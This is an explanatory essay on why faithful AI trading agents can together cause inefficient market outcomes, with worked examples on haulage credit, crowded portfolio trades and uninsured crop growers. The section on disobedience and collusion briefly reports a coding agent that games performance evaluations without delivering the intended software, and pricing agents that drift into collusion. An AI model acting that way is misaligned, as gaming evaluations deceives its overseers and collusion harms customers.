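# When individually aligned AI agents produce collectively inefficient market outcomes

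## Faithful agents, separate principals and what "efficient" means

A market in which AI agents trade can waste resources even if every agent does exactly what its owner wants. The agents' trades move prices that affect other people's incomes and loans, and no owner has a reason to correct this effect. Economists worked out long before AI agents existed that whether such price effects cause waste depends largely on which kinds of insurance and credit people can get.

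Suppose four hundred haulage firms each have an AI agent that bids for freight, buys diesel, sells spare trucks and borrows against the trucks the firm keeps. Every agent is loyal to its firm, and none colludes with another firm's agent. When freight rates are high, each agent borrows to buy more trucks, because that is what its firm would choose. Then rates drop. Firms short of cash have their agents sell trucks to meet loan payments, and the price of used trucks falls. Lenders base credit limits on that price, so they cut credit to every firm that still owns trucks, and more trucks go on sale. If all the firms had borrowed somewhat less while rates were high, truck prices would have fallen less, and every firm might have preferred that. But a firm that borrowed less on its own would have given up profitable freight without affecting truck prices.

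The haulage firms are invented, but parts of the scene are already ordinary business. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) described agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported that the financial company Mercury has given agents their own payment cards.

### Principals, agents and two kinds of alignment

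In economics, a principal is a person or firm that delegates a task, and an agent is whoever carries it out. Each haulage firm is a principal. Its agent is *faithful* if it makes the choice the firm would most want, given prices and information, and serves no other goal.

Faithfulness is a demanding standard because it requires every step from a principal's wishes to an agent's conduct to go right. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe three such steps: the principal works out what she wants, she conveys it to the system, and the system turns it into action. Any of them can fail. In one of their examples, a man tells his phone to "call Jon" at eleven at night, meaning his brother, but wakes his boss because his brother is in the contacts as Jonathan. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, expresses a similar idea as D = U − W, where U is the objective the agent pursues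 and W is its principal's welfare, so a faithful agent has D = 0.

Real agents are not perfectly faithful, and perhaps never will be. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals that designers give an AI system with contracts between people, which rarely cover every circumstance, and conclude that errors in those goals are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Assuming faithfulness is still useful because it rules out agent error as an explanation for waste. If every agent chooses as its principal would, the market reaches the same outcome as if the principals had traded for themselves, so any waste has some other cause. Small random errors would not change the outcome much. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that consumers' agents can make mistakes without distorting prices, provided that each consumer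 is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A shared bias, such as one towards certain marketplaces, would distort prices.

In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the haulage firms' agents are *directly aligned* because each pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effect on third parties. *Social alignment* is broader and requires a system's goals to be consistent with society's, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he doesn't mind and leaves the same software running, it is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

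The two kinds of alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on other people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated for them. Most of Korinek and Balwit's examples, such as surveillance and manipulation, harm people directly. In one example, the harm comes only through prices, because AI systems that displace workers reduce the demand for labour and so lower wages. Economists call this a *pecuniary externality*.

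The idea of social alignment gives limited guidance here. Korinek and Balwit do not want every externality reduced to zero. In one of their examples, a company's AI system takes customers from a rival. The rival is worse off, but Korinek and Balwit still consider the system socially aligned because society has chosen to permit competition that benefits consumers. Some price effects therefore count against an AI system and others do not, and one needs a way to tell them apart.

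Writers on AI governance have raised this general concern without analyzing markets. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls it "arguably insufficient" to align one agent with one person, because people's goals conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) goes further and warns that capable, aligned agents may produce disastrous results together even when their objectives are nearly identical. For markets, economic theory can go beyond warning that aligned agents could produce bad results together and specify much more exactly when they do.

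### Efficiency when every market exists

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. This is a weak standard that doesn't measure fairness, so an outcome in which one person owns nearly everything can pass. Its weakness makes it useful, because if an outcome fails even this test, some feasible change would benefit someone and harm nobody. Korinek and Balwit hold that social alignment can only rest on choices about which society broadly agrees. Such a change is among the safest candidates.

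Whether markets pass the test depends partly on how traders treat prices. A *price-taking* trader treats market prices as given because its own trades are too small to move them. A firm that sells two trucks in a market of many thousands is effectively a price-taker.

It also depends on what people can do about risk. A *state* is one way the future could turn out, such as a freight boom or a freight slump. A *contingent claim* is a contract, like insurance, that pays in one specified state. In 1953, the economist Kenneth Arrow brought risk into the theory of markets by treating the same object in two different states as two different goods. In *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, Geanakoplos gives the example of an apple in New York, which is a different commodity depending on how much it is snowing in Paris. A theory about trading apples for oranges therefore also covers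 trading risk.

Markets are *complete* if people can move money between all dates and states by trade, and *incomplete* if some of these trades are unavailable. Suppose there are two states, boom and slump, and a haulage firm can only save or borrow at a fixed rate. Saving or borrowing changes the firm's money by the same amount in both states, since a loan costs the same to repay in a slump as in a boom. If the firm can also trade an insurance contract that pays 100 in a slump, it can arrange any combination it can afford. To have an extra 100 in the boom only, for example, it saves enough to receive 100 in both states and sells somebody else a policy that pays 100 in a slump. In general, markets are complete only if there are as many independent contracts as states. Magill and Quinzii state this rule in matrix form in *General Equilibrium with Incomplete Markets*. If V is the table of what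 each contract pays in each of S states, markets are complete when the rank of V equals S.

By the *first welfare theorem*, which Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved independently in 1951, voluntary trade leads to a Pareto efficient outcome if markets are complete and perfectly competitive. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define these conditions, markets are complete when people can make every possible trade, including trades in future goods and in effects on third parties. They are perfectly competitive when transactions cost nothing, all information is common knowledge, and no one holds market power. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard this result as a form of alignment, since self-interested decisions produce an outcome a social planner could have aimed for. They point out that this planner would be biased, giving little weight to people who start with little.

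The proof is short, and Geanakoplos considers it the most important argument in neoclassical economics. If some other outcome were better for everyone, each person's share of it would have to cost more at market prices than she had to spend, or she would have bought it already. The total cost would then exceed everyone's combined income, so the economy could not provide that outcome.

This proof does not depend on who does the buying. Perrier proves a version for economies with AI delegates. One of its conditions is that principals bear the cost of any difference between an agent's objective and their own. Faithful agents share their principals' objectives, so there is no such cost. If a market of faithful agents is inefficient, one of the theorem's other conditions must have failed.

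### Efficiency when some markets are missing

The obvious assumption to doubt is that markets are complete. Magill and Quinzii, in their introduction to *Incomplete Markets*, give two reasons why nobody can insure against everything. People have limited time and ability to plan for each contingency, and they break promises when they gain by it, which makes any contract for later delivery costly to monitor and enforce. Cheaper computing has eased the first problem, but they expect the second to persist.

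AI agents may well follow the same pattern. Hadfield and Koh expect agents that search and compare prices to cut the frictions of trade and so bring the economy closer to Arrow and Debreu's ideal. But if broken promises keep an insurance market from existing, faithful agents do not help much, because a faithful agent will break a promise whenever its principal would want it to.

When markets are missing, the proof of the theorem fails at the step where it adds up costs. With complete markets, each person in effect has one budget for all dates and states. With incomplete markets, she has a separate budget for today and for each state, and cannot move money freely among them. A better outcome can then be out of her reach because no contract carries money into the right state, even if the economy as a whole could afford it.

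Any real market looks inefficient beside one that offers insurance against everything, so economists also use a weaker standard. An outcome is *constrained efficient* if even a planner who must work with the same missing markets as private traders cannot make a Pareto improvement. In Magill and Quinzii's version, the planner may change what people consume today and which contracts they hold, but the existing markets then set tomorrow's prices. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1986), in *Existence, Regularity, and Constrained Suboptimality of Competitive Allocations*, proved that market outcomes typically fail even this weaker test when the asset market is incomplete.

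### Disobedience, collusion and pollution

Markets full of AI agents can go wrong in other ways, and it is easy to run these together with the haulage firms' trouble.

An agent may disobey its principal. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives the example of a coding agent that uses its firm's computing capacity to pass performance evaluations without delivering the software the firm intended. A more faithful agent would fix this problem, but not the loss in the haulage market, where the agents are already faithful.

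Agents may also collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews research on local markets made up of two German petrol stations, which found that margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. High prices can arise without any human designing the software to produce them, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls "autonomous algorithmic collusion". Agents can be perfectly faithful to their principals in both this case and the haulage case. The difference is that colluding sellers have power over the price and use it to gain at their customers' expense, whereas the haulage firms have no such power and suffer because they do not act together.

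Pollution is a *technological externality*, an effect on others that does not work through prices. If a factory's agent runs a dirty furnace all night because electricity is cheap then, the neighbours breathe the smoke whatever happens to prices. By contrast, a firm that sells its trucks hurts other truck owners only by lowering the value of their trucks. Missing markets can explain the inefficiency in both cases. Geanakoplos explains that Arrow showed this for pollution, and in the factory's case the missing market is one for smoke. The haulage firms lack insurance against a slump and credit that remains available when truck prices fall.

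### The argument in five premises

The reasoning behind the haulage example is general, and it has five premises.

1. The agents are faithful.
2. Each agent takes prices as given.
3. Some insurance or credit markets are missing.
4. Principals value money differently across states, or face borrowing limits that depend on prices.
5. A coordinated change in behaviour would move prices.

*Conclusion:* a coordinated change can make every principal better off, and no principal gains by making it alone.

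Premises 2 and 5 are consistent because four hundred firms selling two trucks each can change the price even if one firm selling two trucks does not. Premise 5 can still be false. If haulage firms worldwide traded used trucks in a single market, even four hundred of them acting together might not change the price, and the argument would not apply to them.

The second half of the conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2. A faithful agent borrows the amount that is best for its firm at current prices, and the firm's own borrowing does not shift those prices. If the other firms change nothing, borrowing more or less than that amount can only cost the firm money.

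Since each firm starts from its own best choice, borrowing slightly less barely reduces its payoff, much as a small step from the top of a rounded hill loses hardly any height. When all the firms borrow slightly less, the resulting price change is not negligible in the same way. Whether that change does any good depends on premises 3 and 4. A higher price for used trucks helps sellers and hurts buyers by the same amount of money, so the effects cancel out if both sides value money equally. The *marginal value of money* is what one more unit of money in a given state is worth to a person, measured against money today. Full insurance would make these values equal. Without it, a firm selling trucks to stay in business may value an extra thousand far more than the cash-rich firm buying them, and a higher price then moves money to the firm that values it more.

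Borrowing limits work differently. If lenders base them on the price of trucks, a higher price keeps credit available even to firms that don't plan to sell their trucks. Dávila and Korinek (2018), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, distinguish between distributive externalities, which come from incomplete insurance, and collateral externalities, which come from borrowing limits that depend on prices.

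Firms that had hoped to buy trucks cheaply in the slump lose if the price holds up, so a change that benefits every principal may have to include a payment to those firms in the good year. The definition of constrained efficiency allows the planner to arrange this payment.

The argument also holds without the forced sales in the haulage example. Magill and Quinzii work through a case with no debt and no slump. A large number of identical people each start with a stock of goods, eat some of it and save the rest as capital. In the next period, firms combine the capital with labour. Some people turn out to have a lot of labour to sell and others only a little, and nobody can buy insurance against having little. The total amount of labour is always the same, so the economy as a whole faces no risk.

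Suppose everybody saves slightly less than the amount that is individually best. The direct cost is close to zero, for the reason just given. With less capital about, wages fall and the return on capital rises. For a person with an average amount of labour to sell, the two changes offset each other exactly. A person with a bad draw loses less in wages than she gains on her capital, and a person with a good draw loses more. On balance money moves from the lucky to the unlucky, who value it more. To a first approximation, the change in each person's expected welfare is

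dU = β · cov(u′, ℓ) · dw,

where β is the weight people put on the future, u′ is the value of an extra unit of consumption in the second period, ℓ is the amount of labour a person has to sell and dw is the change in the wage. The covariance is negative, because people with less to sell are poorer and value an extra unit more. The wage change is negative too, so the product is positive, and everyone is better off before the draw takes place.

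The lower wage partly replaces the insurance that people could not buy. A single saver who cut back would not change wages and would gain nothing. Faithful agents saving on these people's behalf would still save too much.

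## Why price effects on other people usually cancel out

The example of savers who all gain by saving a little less would have puzzled most economists of the mid-twentieth century. They held that when one person's trades change the prices other people face, money moves from some people to others without any overall loss. This is true under certain conditions, and the haulage firms' losses count as waste only where those conditions fail.

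### Pigou's mistake and Viner's distinction

The argument grew out of an error by the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou. In *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), he claimed that a competitive industry whose costs rise as it grows will produce too much, and that a tax should reduce its output. The economist Margolis explains the claim with the market for shoes. Suppose shoemakers sell a thousand pairs at 50 each, and one more sale raises the price of every pair to 50.01. Buyers now spend about 60 more in total, 50.01 on the extra pair and another 10 on the thousand pairs they would have bought anyway. Pigou treated the whole 60 as the cost of the extra pair to society. Since its buyer pays only 50.01, he concluded that people buy too many shoes.

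The American economist Allyn Young found the mistake within a year. He wrote in a review that higher prices for land and other inputs do not use up any more resources and "merely represent transferences of purchasing power". The extra 10 that shoe buyers spend is extra income for shoemakers. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, describes how slowly Pigou changed his position. In 1920 Pigou accepted Young's point about input prices but kept the tax, arguing that a growing industry also has to combine its inputs less efficiently, which he illustrated with two roads.

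In the version that later economists used, one road is broad but rough and the other is smooth but narrow. Suppose a trip always takes 60 minutes on the rough road, and takes 20 minutes on the smooth road plus one minute for every ten trucks using it. Drivers choose the smooth road until 400 trucks are on it, at which point it also takes 60 minutes and nobody gains from the better surface. If 200 of those trucks went back to the rough road, their own trips would take no longer and the other 200 would save 20 minutes each.

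Pigou was right that a tax could bring this about, but the example did not support his claim about industries with rising costs. Trucks on a crowded road slow each other down directly and no one gains the time they lose, whereas when a price rises, the extra money buyers pay goes to sellers. Frank Knight showed in 1924 that a private owner of the smooth road would charge a toll with the same effect as the tax, and Pigou dropped the road example from later editions of his book.

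Jacob Viner introduced the terms *pecuniary* and *technological* diseconomies, which are still used, in a September 1930 talk to an economics society in Vienna that he published the next year. Gehrke (2019), in *Three outstanding NOeG presentations*, quotes his examples. An industry that expands buys more labour and materials and so tends to raise their prices, which is a pecuniary effect. If its trucks also congest the roads and raise the cost of transport, that effect is technological. Viner thought that pecuniary effects were of "indisputable practical importance" and had trouble finding convincing cases of technological ones.

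An important price effect is not necessarily wasteful. In 1943 Howard Ellis and William Fellner restated Young's point in general terms: when an industry's growth raises the pay of land or labour already in use, the extra pay is a rent, and "rent is not a cost in social resources". According to Lagueux's *Learning from the debate on externalities*, most economists welcomed this conclusion because the effects that had seemed most significant no longer gave governments a reason to intervene.

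In 1954 Tibor Scitovsky of Stanford drew the wider conclusion that a competitive market is Pareto efficient unless people affect one another through "direct interdependence", meaning effects that bypass the market. Medema (2020), in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*, goes through the four kinds Scitovsky listed, which did not include price effects. Scitovsky thought only one was clearly important, the satisfaction or envy that people feel at what others have. He thought regulation usually dealt with smoke and noise, and patents with inventions that anyone could copy. He could find hardly any examples of firms helping or harming each other's production, apart from rural ones such as an orchard that feeds a neighbour's bees.

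Scitovsky did find a second concept of external economies, one that included price effects, in work on how poor countries industrialise. The problem there is how to divide savings among investments, and an investment's own profit may be a poor guide to its value. But Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, reports that within the theory of competitive markets, economists usually set price effects aside as irrelevant to efficiency. Arrow's 1969 definition of an externality as an effect that has no market supports this. Trucks have a market, so a change in their price is not an externality in Arrow's sense.

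### The two steps

The modern argument starts with a small rise, dp, in one price, say that of used trucks. Let x_i be the number of trucks that person i buys, which is negative if she sells. Each person pays or receives more for the trucks she was going to trade anyway, and she may decide to trade a different number.

The first effect costs person i an amount x_i · dp, which is a gain if she is a seller. Adding up over everyone gives

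total change in money = −dp · Σ x_i = 0.

The sum is zero because the market clears: for every truck that one person buys, another person sells one.

The second effect is negligible if the price change is small. Suppose a firm gets a benefit of 20q − q²/2 from q tanks of diesel. At a price of 10 it buys 10 tanks, because the tenth is worth just what it costs, and the firm comes out 50 ahead. If the price rises to 10.10, the firm cuts back to 9.9 tanks and comes out 49.005 ahead, a loss of 0.995. It would have lost 1.000 if it had kept buying 10 tanks, so changing its behaviour saved it only 0.005. If the price rise is half as large, that saving shrinks to about a quarter, while the loss on the original 10 tanks shrinks only to half, so for a small enough change we can ignore the saving and count only the money transferred.

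Economists call this the envelope theorem. A small step away from the best choice costs next to nothing, as with the haulage firms' borrowing. The same holds for a seller who offers slightly more. It doesn't hold for a buyer large enough to keep the price down by buying less, because the last unit it buys is worth more to it than the price. The argument also requires that prices affect people only through what they pay and receive, which isn't true if lenders tie a firm's credit limit to the price of its trucks. In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) set out the same two steps for a whole economy, then show how hidden information and missing markets make them fail.

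So far the gains and losses are sums of money. Write m_i for person i's marginal value of money in the state where the price changes. In today's money, the total change is

−dp · Σ m_i x_i.

If the marginal value of money, m_i, is the same m for everybody, it factors out of the sum and leaves −dp · m · Σ x_i, which is zero again. If m_i differs between people, the sum need not be zero. The argument relies on equal marginal values of money only at this step.

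The condition is that m_i, the value of money at the time of the price change relative to money today, is the same for everyone, which can hold even if rich and poor people get different satisfaction from a coin. For a price change today, m_i equals one for everyone by definition, since it compares money today with itself, so the condition matters only when the price change lies in an uncertain future. Suppose truck prices may change in a slump, and people can trade a contract that costs 0.30 today and pays 1 in a slump. Anyone who values a unit of money in a slump at more than 0.30 today buys more of the contract, and anyone who values it at less sells, until an extra unit in the slump is worth 0.30 to each of them. If a higher truck price then moves 1,000 from buyers to sellers, the sellers' gain and the buyers' loss are both worth 300 today, and no payment between them could leave both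 sides better off.

Without the contract, nothing makes these values equal. Since the x_i add up to zero, the total for N people becomes −dp · N · cov(m, x). The covariance is positive if the people who buy trucks in a slump tend to be those who need money most. A similar covariance made the savers better off when wages fell.

### The last space on the ferry

The argument is easiest to see when an agent clearly harms someone. Suppose AI agents are bidding for the last truck space on tonight's ferry. A flower firm would pay up to 300, and a furniture firm up to 200. The flower firm's agent wins at a price of 200, so the flower firm is 100 better off.

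Now a third agent arrives, working for a firm that would pay up to 500 to ship a load of medicine. It outbids the flower firm at 300. The flower firm loses the 100 it would have gained, but the ferry company gains 100 because it receives 300 instead of 200, so these two effects cancel. The medicine firm pays 300 for space worth 500 to it, a gain of 200. That is also the total gain for everyone, because the space now carries a load worth 500 instead of one worth 300.

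The medicine firm's agent did not consider the flower firm, and did not need to, because its principal's own gain already equalled the total gain. The flower firm could not have paid the medicine firm to stay away either, because that would have cost at least 200 for the medicine firm alone, and the flower firm stood to gain only 100. In Korinek and Balwit's example, the company that loses customers to a rival's AI system is in much the same position as the flower firm, which helps explain why they do not count its loss against the system.

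The outcome may still be unfair. If the flower firm is a struggling family business and the ferry company belongs to a billionaire, that is a reason to redistribute money, but not to give the flower firm the space.

### Ten allocators and one signal

*Penalize the Common Trade* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that AI agents do waste something when their trades move prices against one another. It considers systems that decide how much of a portfolio to put into each asset. Such systems may run on quite different software and still make nearly the same trade if they learn from the same data and pursue similar goals.

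Their model has N of these allocators, all of which observe the same signal that an asset will do well. Allocator i chooses an exposure x_i, and the exposures add up to Q. The more the allocators buy in total, the more they push up the price and the lower their return. Allocator i maximises

u_i = a·x_i − L·x_i·(x_i + Q₋ᵢ) − (h/2)·x_i²,

where a is the expected return before any price impact, Q₋ᵢ is the exposure of all the others, and h is the cost of bearing risk. The coefficient L is the sum of two parts: λ, the effect of buying on the price, and η, the loss the allocators expect if they later have to sell off their positions.

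Each allocator takes the others' choices as given and stops when a little more exposure no longer raises its own utility. Since all are alike, they end up at

x = a / (h + L(N + 1)).

If a planner chose the exposures to maximise the sum of the allocators' utilities, the result would be

x = a / (h + 2LN),

which is smaller whenever there are at least two allocators. Benhamou and colleagues work out a case with ten allocators, a = h = 1 and L = 0.1. Left alone, each takes an exposure of 0.476, where 0.333 would be best for the ten jointly. Together they hold 1.429 too much, and the loss is 0.306 in the model's units of utility.

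The proposed remedy is a toll of L·x_i·Q₋ᵢ on each allocator. The toll is zero for an allocator whose trade nobody shares, and it grows with the others' exposure. With the toll, each allocator's best choice is exactly 0.333, and a similar result holds if the allocators differ in their beliefs and risk costs. Each allocator pays 0.1, for a total of 1.0 across all ten. That is more than three times the 0.306 they gain from trading less, so they benefit only if they get most of the money back.

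Benhamou and colleagues also tested a simpler penalty using the prices of ten exchange-traded funds from January 2012 to July 2026. Applied to a portfolio that buys recent winners, it reduced the largest peak-to-trough fall from 23.6% to 14.1%. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from −3.3 to 18.4 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The test measured only one investor's risk, so it can't show whether crowded trading makes the market as a whole worse off. Benhamou and colleagues say that linking the result to AI crowding at all would require data on who holds and trades what.

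### Who is on the other side of the trade

When the ten allocators drive up the price of the assets they buy, they pay more and the sellers receive more. The model contains no sellers, so its "social" optimum is the best outcome for the allocators alone.

To include the sellers, we set η to zero for now, so that L is purely an effect on price. We assume that the sellers take prices as given, and that the price rises as the allocators buy because the sellers least attached to their assets sell first. The sellers then receive λQ² more than they would at the starting price. Half of that, λQ²/2, compensates them for giving up units they value above the starting price, and the other half is their gain. The totals below are for ten allocators and assume that the allocators get all the toll money back. Some rows differ by 0.001 because of rounding.

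| | Exposure of each allocator | Allocators' gain | Sellers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the toll | 0.333 | 1.667 | 0.556 | 2.222 |
| Without the toll | 0.476 | 1.361 | 1.134 | 2.494 |
| If allocators took the price as given | 0.500 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 2.500 |

The allocators gain the promised 0.306 from the toll, but the sellers lose 0.578. If we count the sellers too, the best exposure is 0.5, which is what price-taking allocators would choose. Even without a toll, the allocators choose slightly less than that, because each is large enough to lower the price a little by buying less. The toll makes all ten cut their buying together, as a cartel of buyers would. Margolis makes this objection to correcting price effects in general, writing that it "merely mimics monopsony power", the power of a single buyer to get a lower price by buying less.

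The objection gets stronger as the number of allocators grows. Benhamou and colleagues show that total exposure then approaches a/L without the toll and a/(2L) with it, while the stated loss approaches a²/(4L), or 2.5 with these numbers. Each allocator is by then too small to affect the price, so the cancellation argument implies that nothing is wasted, yet the stated loss is larger than it is with fewer allocators. Half the competitive quantity is what a single buyer would choose here. The best number of trucks on the smooth road was also half the number that drivers chose, and the algebra is the same. But the sellers here receive the higher price, while nobody received the minutes lost in traffic.

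Pigou had tried a similar defence. After conceding to Young, he kept his claim for one case, in which a country pays higher rents to foreign landowners through the price of its imports. If only the country's own residents count, the higher rents are a pure loss. McDonald recounts that Ellis and Fellner found little or no merit even in this argument. Pigou left it out of his fourth edition in 1932. Greenwald and Stiglitz state explicitly that the transfers cancel only if all profits go to people within the economy. The sellers in an asset market are inside the economy and may well have faithful agents of their own.

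My numbers for the sellers generously assume that the assets are worth more to the allocators, perhaps because the allocators can bear the risk more easily.

If the signal is only early news about returns, the sellers forgo whatever the allocators earn, so the gain a is also a transfer. There might then be good reason to want less of this trading, but it would be the risk that allocators take on in competing for the same money, not their effect on the price.

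The liquidation loss η is another matter. Benhamou and colleagues add it to λ as if the two were alike, but some of it may be a cost that nobody else receives as income. If all of it is, the best exposure for allocators and sellers together becomes

x = a / (h + (λ + 2η)N),

and the toll that achieves it is (η − λ/(N − 1))·x_i·Q₋ᵢ. With many allocators this is close to a charge for liquidation losses alone. Suppose λ and η are 0.05 each. The best exposure is then 0.4, so the allocators do take too much at 0.476, but the right toll rate is 0.044 and not the 0.1 that Benhamou and colleagues propose. Real losses need not be large to tip the balance. With ten allocators and L = 0.1, exposure is too high as soon as η exceeds 0.01.

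The net loss from a liquidation depends on how much the asset is worth to the buyer. Suppose an asset is worth 100 to a fund that has to sell it for 80. If it is also worth 100 to the buyer, the buyer gains the 20 that the fund loses. If the buyer can make less use of it and values it at 85, the buyer gains only 5, and the other 15 is lost. The harms in the haulage example, from missing insurance and from credit tied to prices, cannot arise in the crowding game because an extra unit of money is worth the same to every allocator and nobody faces a borrowing limit.

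## A worked example with two groups of producers

Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, built an example to test what happens to Scitovsky's conclusion when people cannot insure. It is small enough to check by hand, and its price effects fail to cancel. The producers in the paper make their own plans, but in the version below each leaves the planning to a faithful AI agent. This change leaves the arithmetic the same, because a faithful agent picks the plan its principal would have picked.

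### Two crops and two kinds of weather

The paper calls its two goods X and Y. Here, X is wheat and Y is beans. There are as many wheat growers as bean growers, and enough of each that no single grower affects prices. Next year will be either dry (state 1) or wet (state 2), with equal probability.

Each grower's agent has to choose seed before anyone knows the weather. One kind of seed yields only in a dry year and the other only in a wet year. A wheat grower who plants nothing but dry-year seed harvests 2 units in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. With nothing but wet-year seed, she harvests 1 unit in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. She can also divide her land between the two, so her harvests x₁ and x₂ satisfy

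x₁/2 + x₂/1 = 1.

For bean growers the yields are the other way round:

y₁/1 + y₂/2 = 1.

In the paper's notation, the yields are a = (2, 1) for wheat and b = (1, 2) for beans. After the harvest the growers trade, and everyone eats some of both crops. Eating x of wheat and y of beans gives a utility of √x + √y. Each further unit of a crop adds less utility than the one before, so growers dislike risk. Nobody can buy insurance against the weather.

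Let p be the price of beans in units of wheat. With these tastes, a grower trades until she holds p² times as much wheat as beans. Since everyone does the same, the two harvests must be in that proportion too, which gives

p = √(x/y),

where x and y are now the harvests of a typical wheat grower and a typical bean grower. After trading, a wheat grower ends up with a utility of √((1 + 1/p)·x) and a bean grower with √((1 + p)·y).

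A wheat grower's agent takes the prices p₁ and p₂ as given and chooses the seed that maximises the average of her utility in the two years. Her best harvest in year i is

xᵢ = aᵢ²(1 + 1/pᵢ) / [a₁(1 + 1/p₁) + a₂(1 + 1/p₂)].

The agent therefore favours the year in which the land yields more wheat and the year in which wheat is expensive. In this example these two effects oppose each other, because wheat is expensive when the weather is bad for growing it.

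The market is in equilibrium when the agents' plans produce the prices the agents expected, which here are p₁ = 1.5874 and p₂ = 0.6300. At these prices the best dry-year wheat harvest is 4 × 1.630 / (2 × 1.630 + 2.587) = 1.1150, and the rest of the land yields 0.4425 in a wet year. Bean growers harvest 0.4425 in a dry year and 1.1150 in a wet one. The ratio of the dry-year harvests is 2.52, and its square root is 1.587, which matches the expected p₁.

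In a dry year, a wheat grower gets a utility of 1.348 and a bean grower gets 1.070. In a wet year, the two values are reversed. Every grower's expected utility is 1.2091.

### A better plan that nobody adopts alone

At this equilibrium, each grower has about 56% of her land in the seed that suits her crop's better year. If all the agents raised that share to about 60%, wheat growers would harvest 1.2035 in a dry year and 0.3983 in a wet one, with the figures again reversed for beans. Every grower's expected utility would rise to 1.2106, which illustrates Lee and Zeckhauser's result that everyone gains when everyone takes more risk.

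The table shows what a wheat grower gets if she or others depart from either plan. The paper reports the outcomes when every grower follows the market plan and when every grower follows the joint plan. The other figures are new calculations from the paper's formulas.

| What the growers do | This grower's wheat harvest (dry, wet) | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the market plan | 1.1150, 0.4425 | 1.2091 |
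| She alone switches to the joint plan | 1.2035, 0.3983 | 1.2079 |
| Everyone follows the joint plan | 1.2035, 0.3983 | 1.2106 |
| Everyone else follows the joint plan, and she returns to the market plan | 1.1150, 0.4425 | 1.2130 |
| Everyone else follows the joint plan, and she does whatever is best for her | 1.070, 0.465 | 1.2133 |

A faithful agent will not switch to the joint plan alone, because its principal would fall from 1.2091 to 1.2079. It will also abandon the plan if the others adopt it. Wheat is then even scarcer in wet years and sells for more, so a grower profits from having more of it to sell. Her best response is to take less risk than she did in the original market. Defecting gains her 0.0027, almost twice the 0.0015 she gained from the joint plan. Unless something such as a contract binds the growers, their agents will bring the market back to 1.2091.

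By the same figures, planting more of the riskier seed, as the joint plan requires, lowers a grower's payoff by 0.0012 if prices don't change. When everyone does it, the resulting change in prices raises her payoff by 0.0027. She gets that benefit whether or not she plants more of the seed herself, so her agent has no reason to do so.

### Prices as a poor substitute for insurance

The price change helps because wheat growers and bean growers need wheat at different times. At the market equilibrium, a wheat grower would give up as many as 2 units of wheat in a dry year to have 1 more in a wet year. A bean grower would give up 1 unit in a wet year for anything above 1.26 units in a dry year. Both would therefore benefit from a contract, signed before the season, to trade a small amount of wheat at a rate of 1.5 dry-year units for each wet-year unit. Such a contract would be a form of insurance,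 which the example assumes is unavailable.

The joint plan imitates it through the price of wheat. In dry years, when wheat growers are well off, the plan lowers the price from 0.630 to 0.575 units of beans. In wet years, when they are badly off, it raises the price from 1.587 to 1.738. Money therefore moves to whichever group is short of it, from wheat growers to bean growers in dry years and from bean growers to wheat growers in wet years.

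This differs from the toll on crowded trades, which helped the ten allocators at the expense of the people selling to them. Here the count includes both sides of every trade, and both gain.

The calculations indicate that each grower is failing to do something that would mainly benefit others who grow the same crop, so the obstacle is not rivalry between wheat growers and bean growers. Suppose all the wheat growers switch to the joint plan while the bean growers stay as they are. Wheat growers then get 1.2111 and bean growers 1.2087. If the bean growers switch too, both groups get 1.2106. An association of either wheat growers or bean growers would therefore choose the riskier joint plan whatever the other group did. Lee and Zeckhauser's diagram shows much the same thing: close to the equilibrium, the wheat growers' welfare depends on their own joint choice of seed but not on the bean growers'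 choice.

### How much is at stake

With full insurance, growers of each crop would put two-thirds of their land into the seed suited to that crop's better year, and everyone would share both harvests equally. In either kind of weather, each grower would then eat 0.667 units of one crop and 0.167 of the other, for a utility of 1.2247. This benchmark is also a new calculation.

The lack of insurance therefore leaves each grower worse off by 0.0157, and coordination recovers only 0.0015 of that, about a tenth. The joint plan is worth the same to a grower as 0.25% more of both crops every year, and full insurance is worth the same as 2.6% more.

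Larger risks raise both figures without changing the proportion much. If the better seed yields ten times as much as the other instead of twice as much, the best joint plan is worth about 1.7% of consumption and full insurance about 24%. Creating the missing market would therefore help far more than only coordinating the agents. In this example, growers could be fully insured without a weather contract if each exchanged a half-share in her farm for a half-share in a farm that grows the other crop, because everyone would then have the same income in every year.

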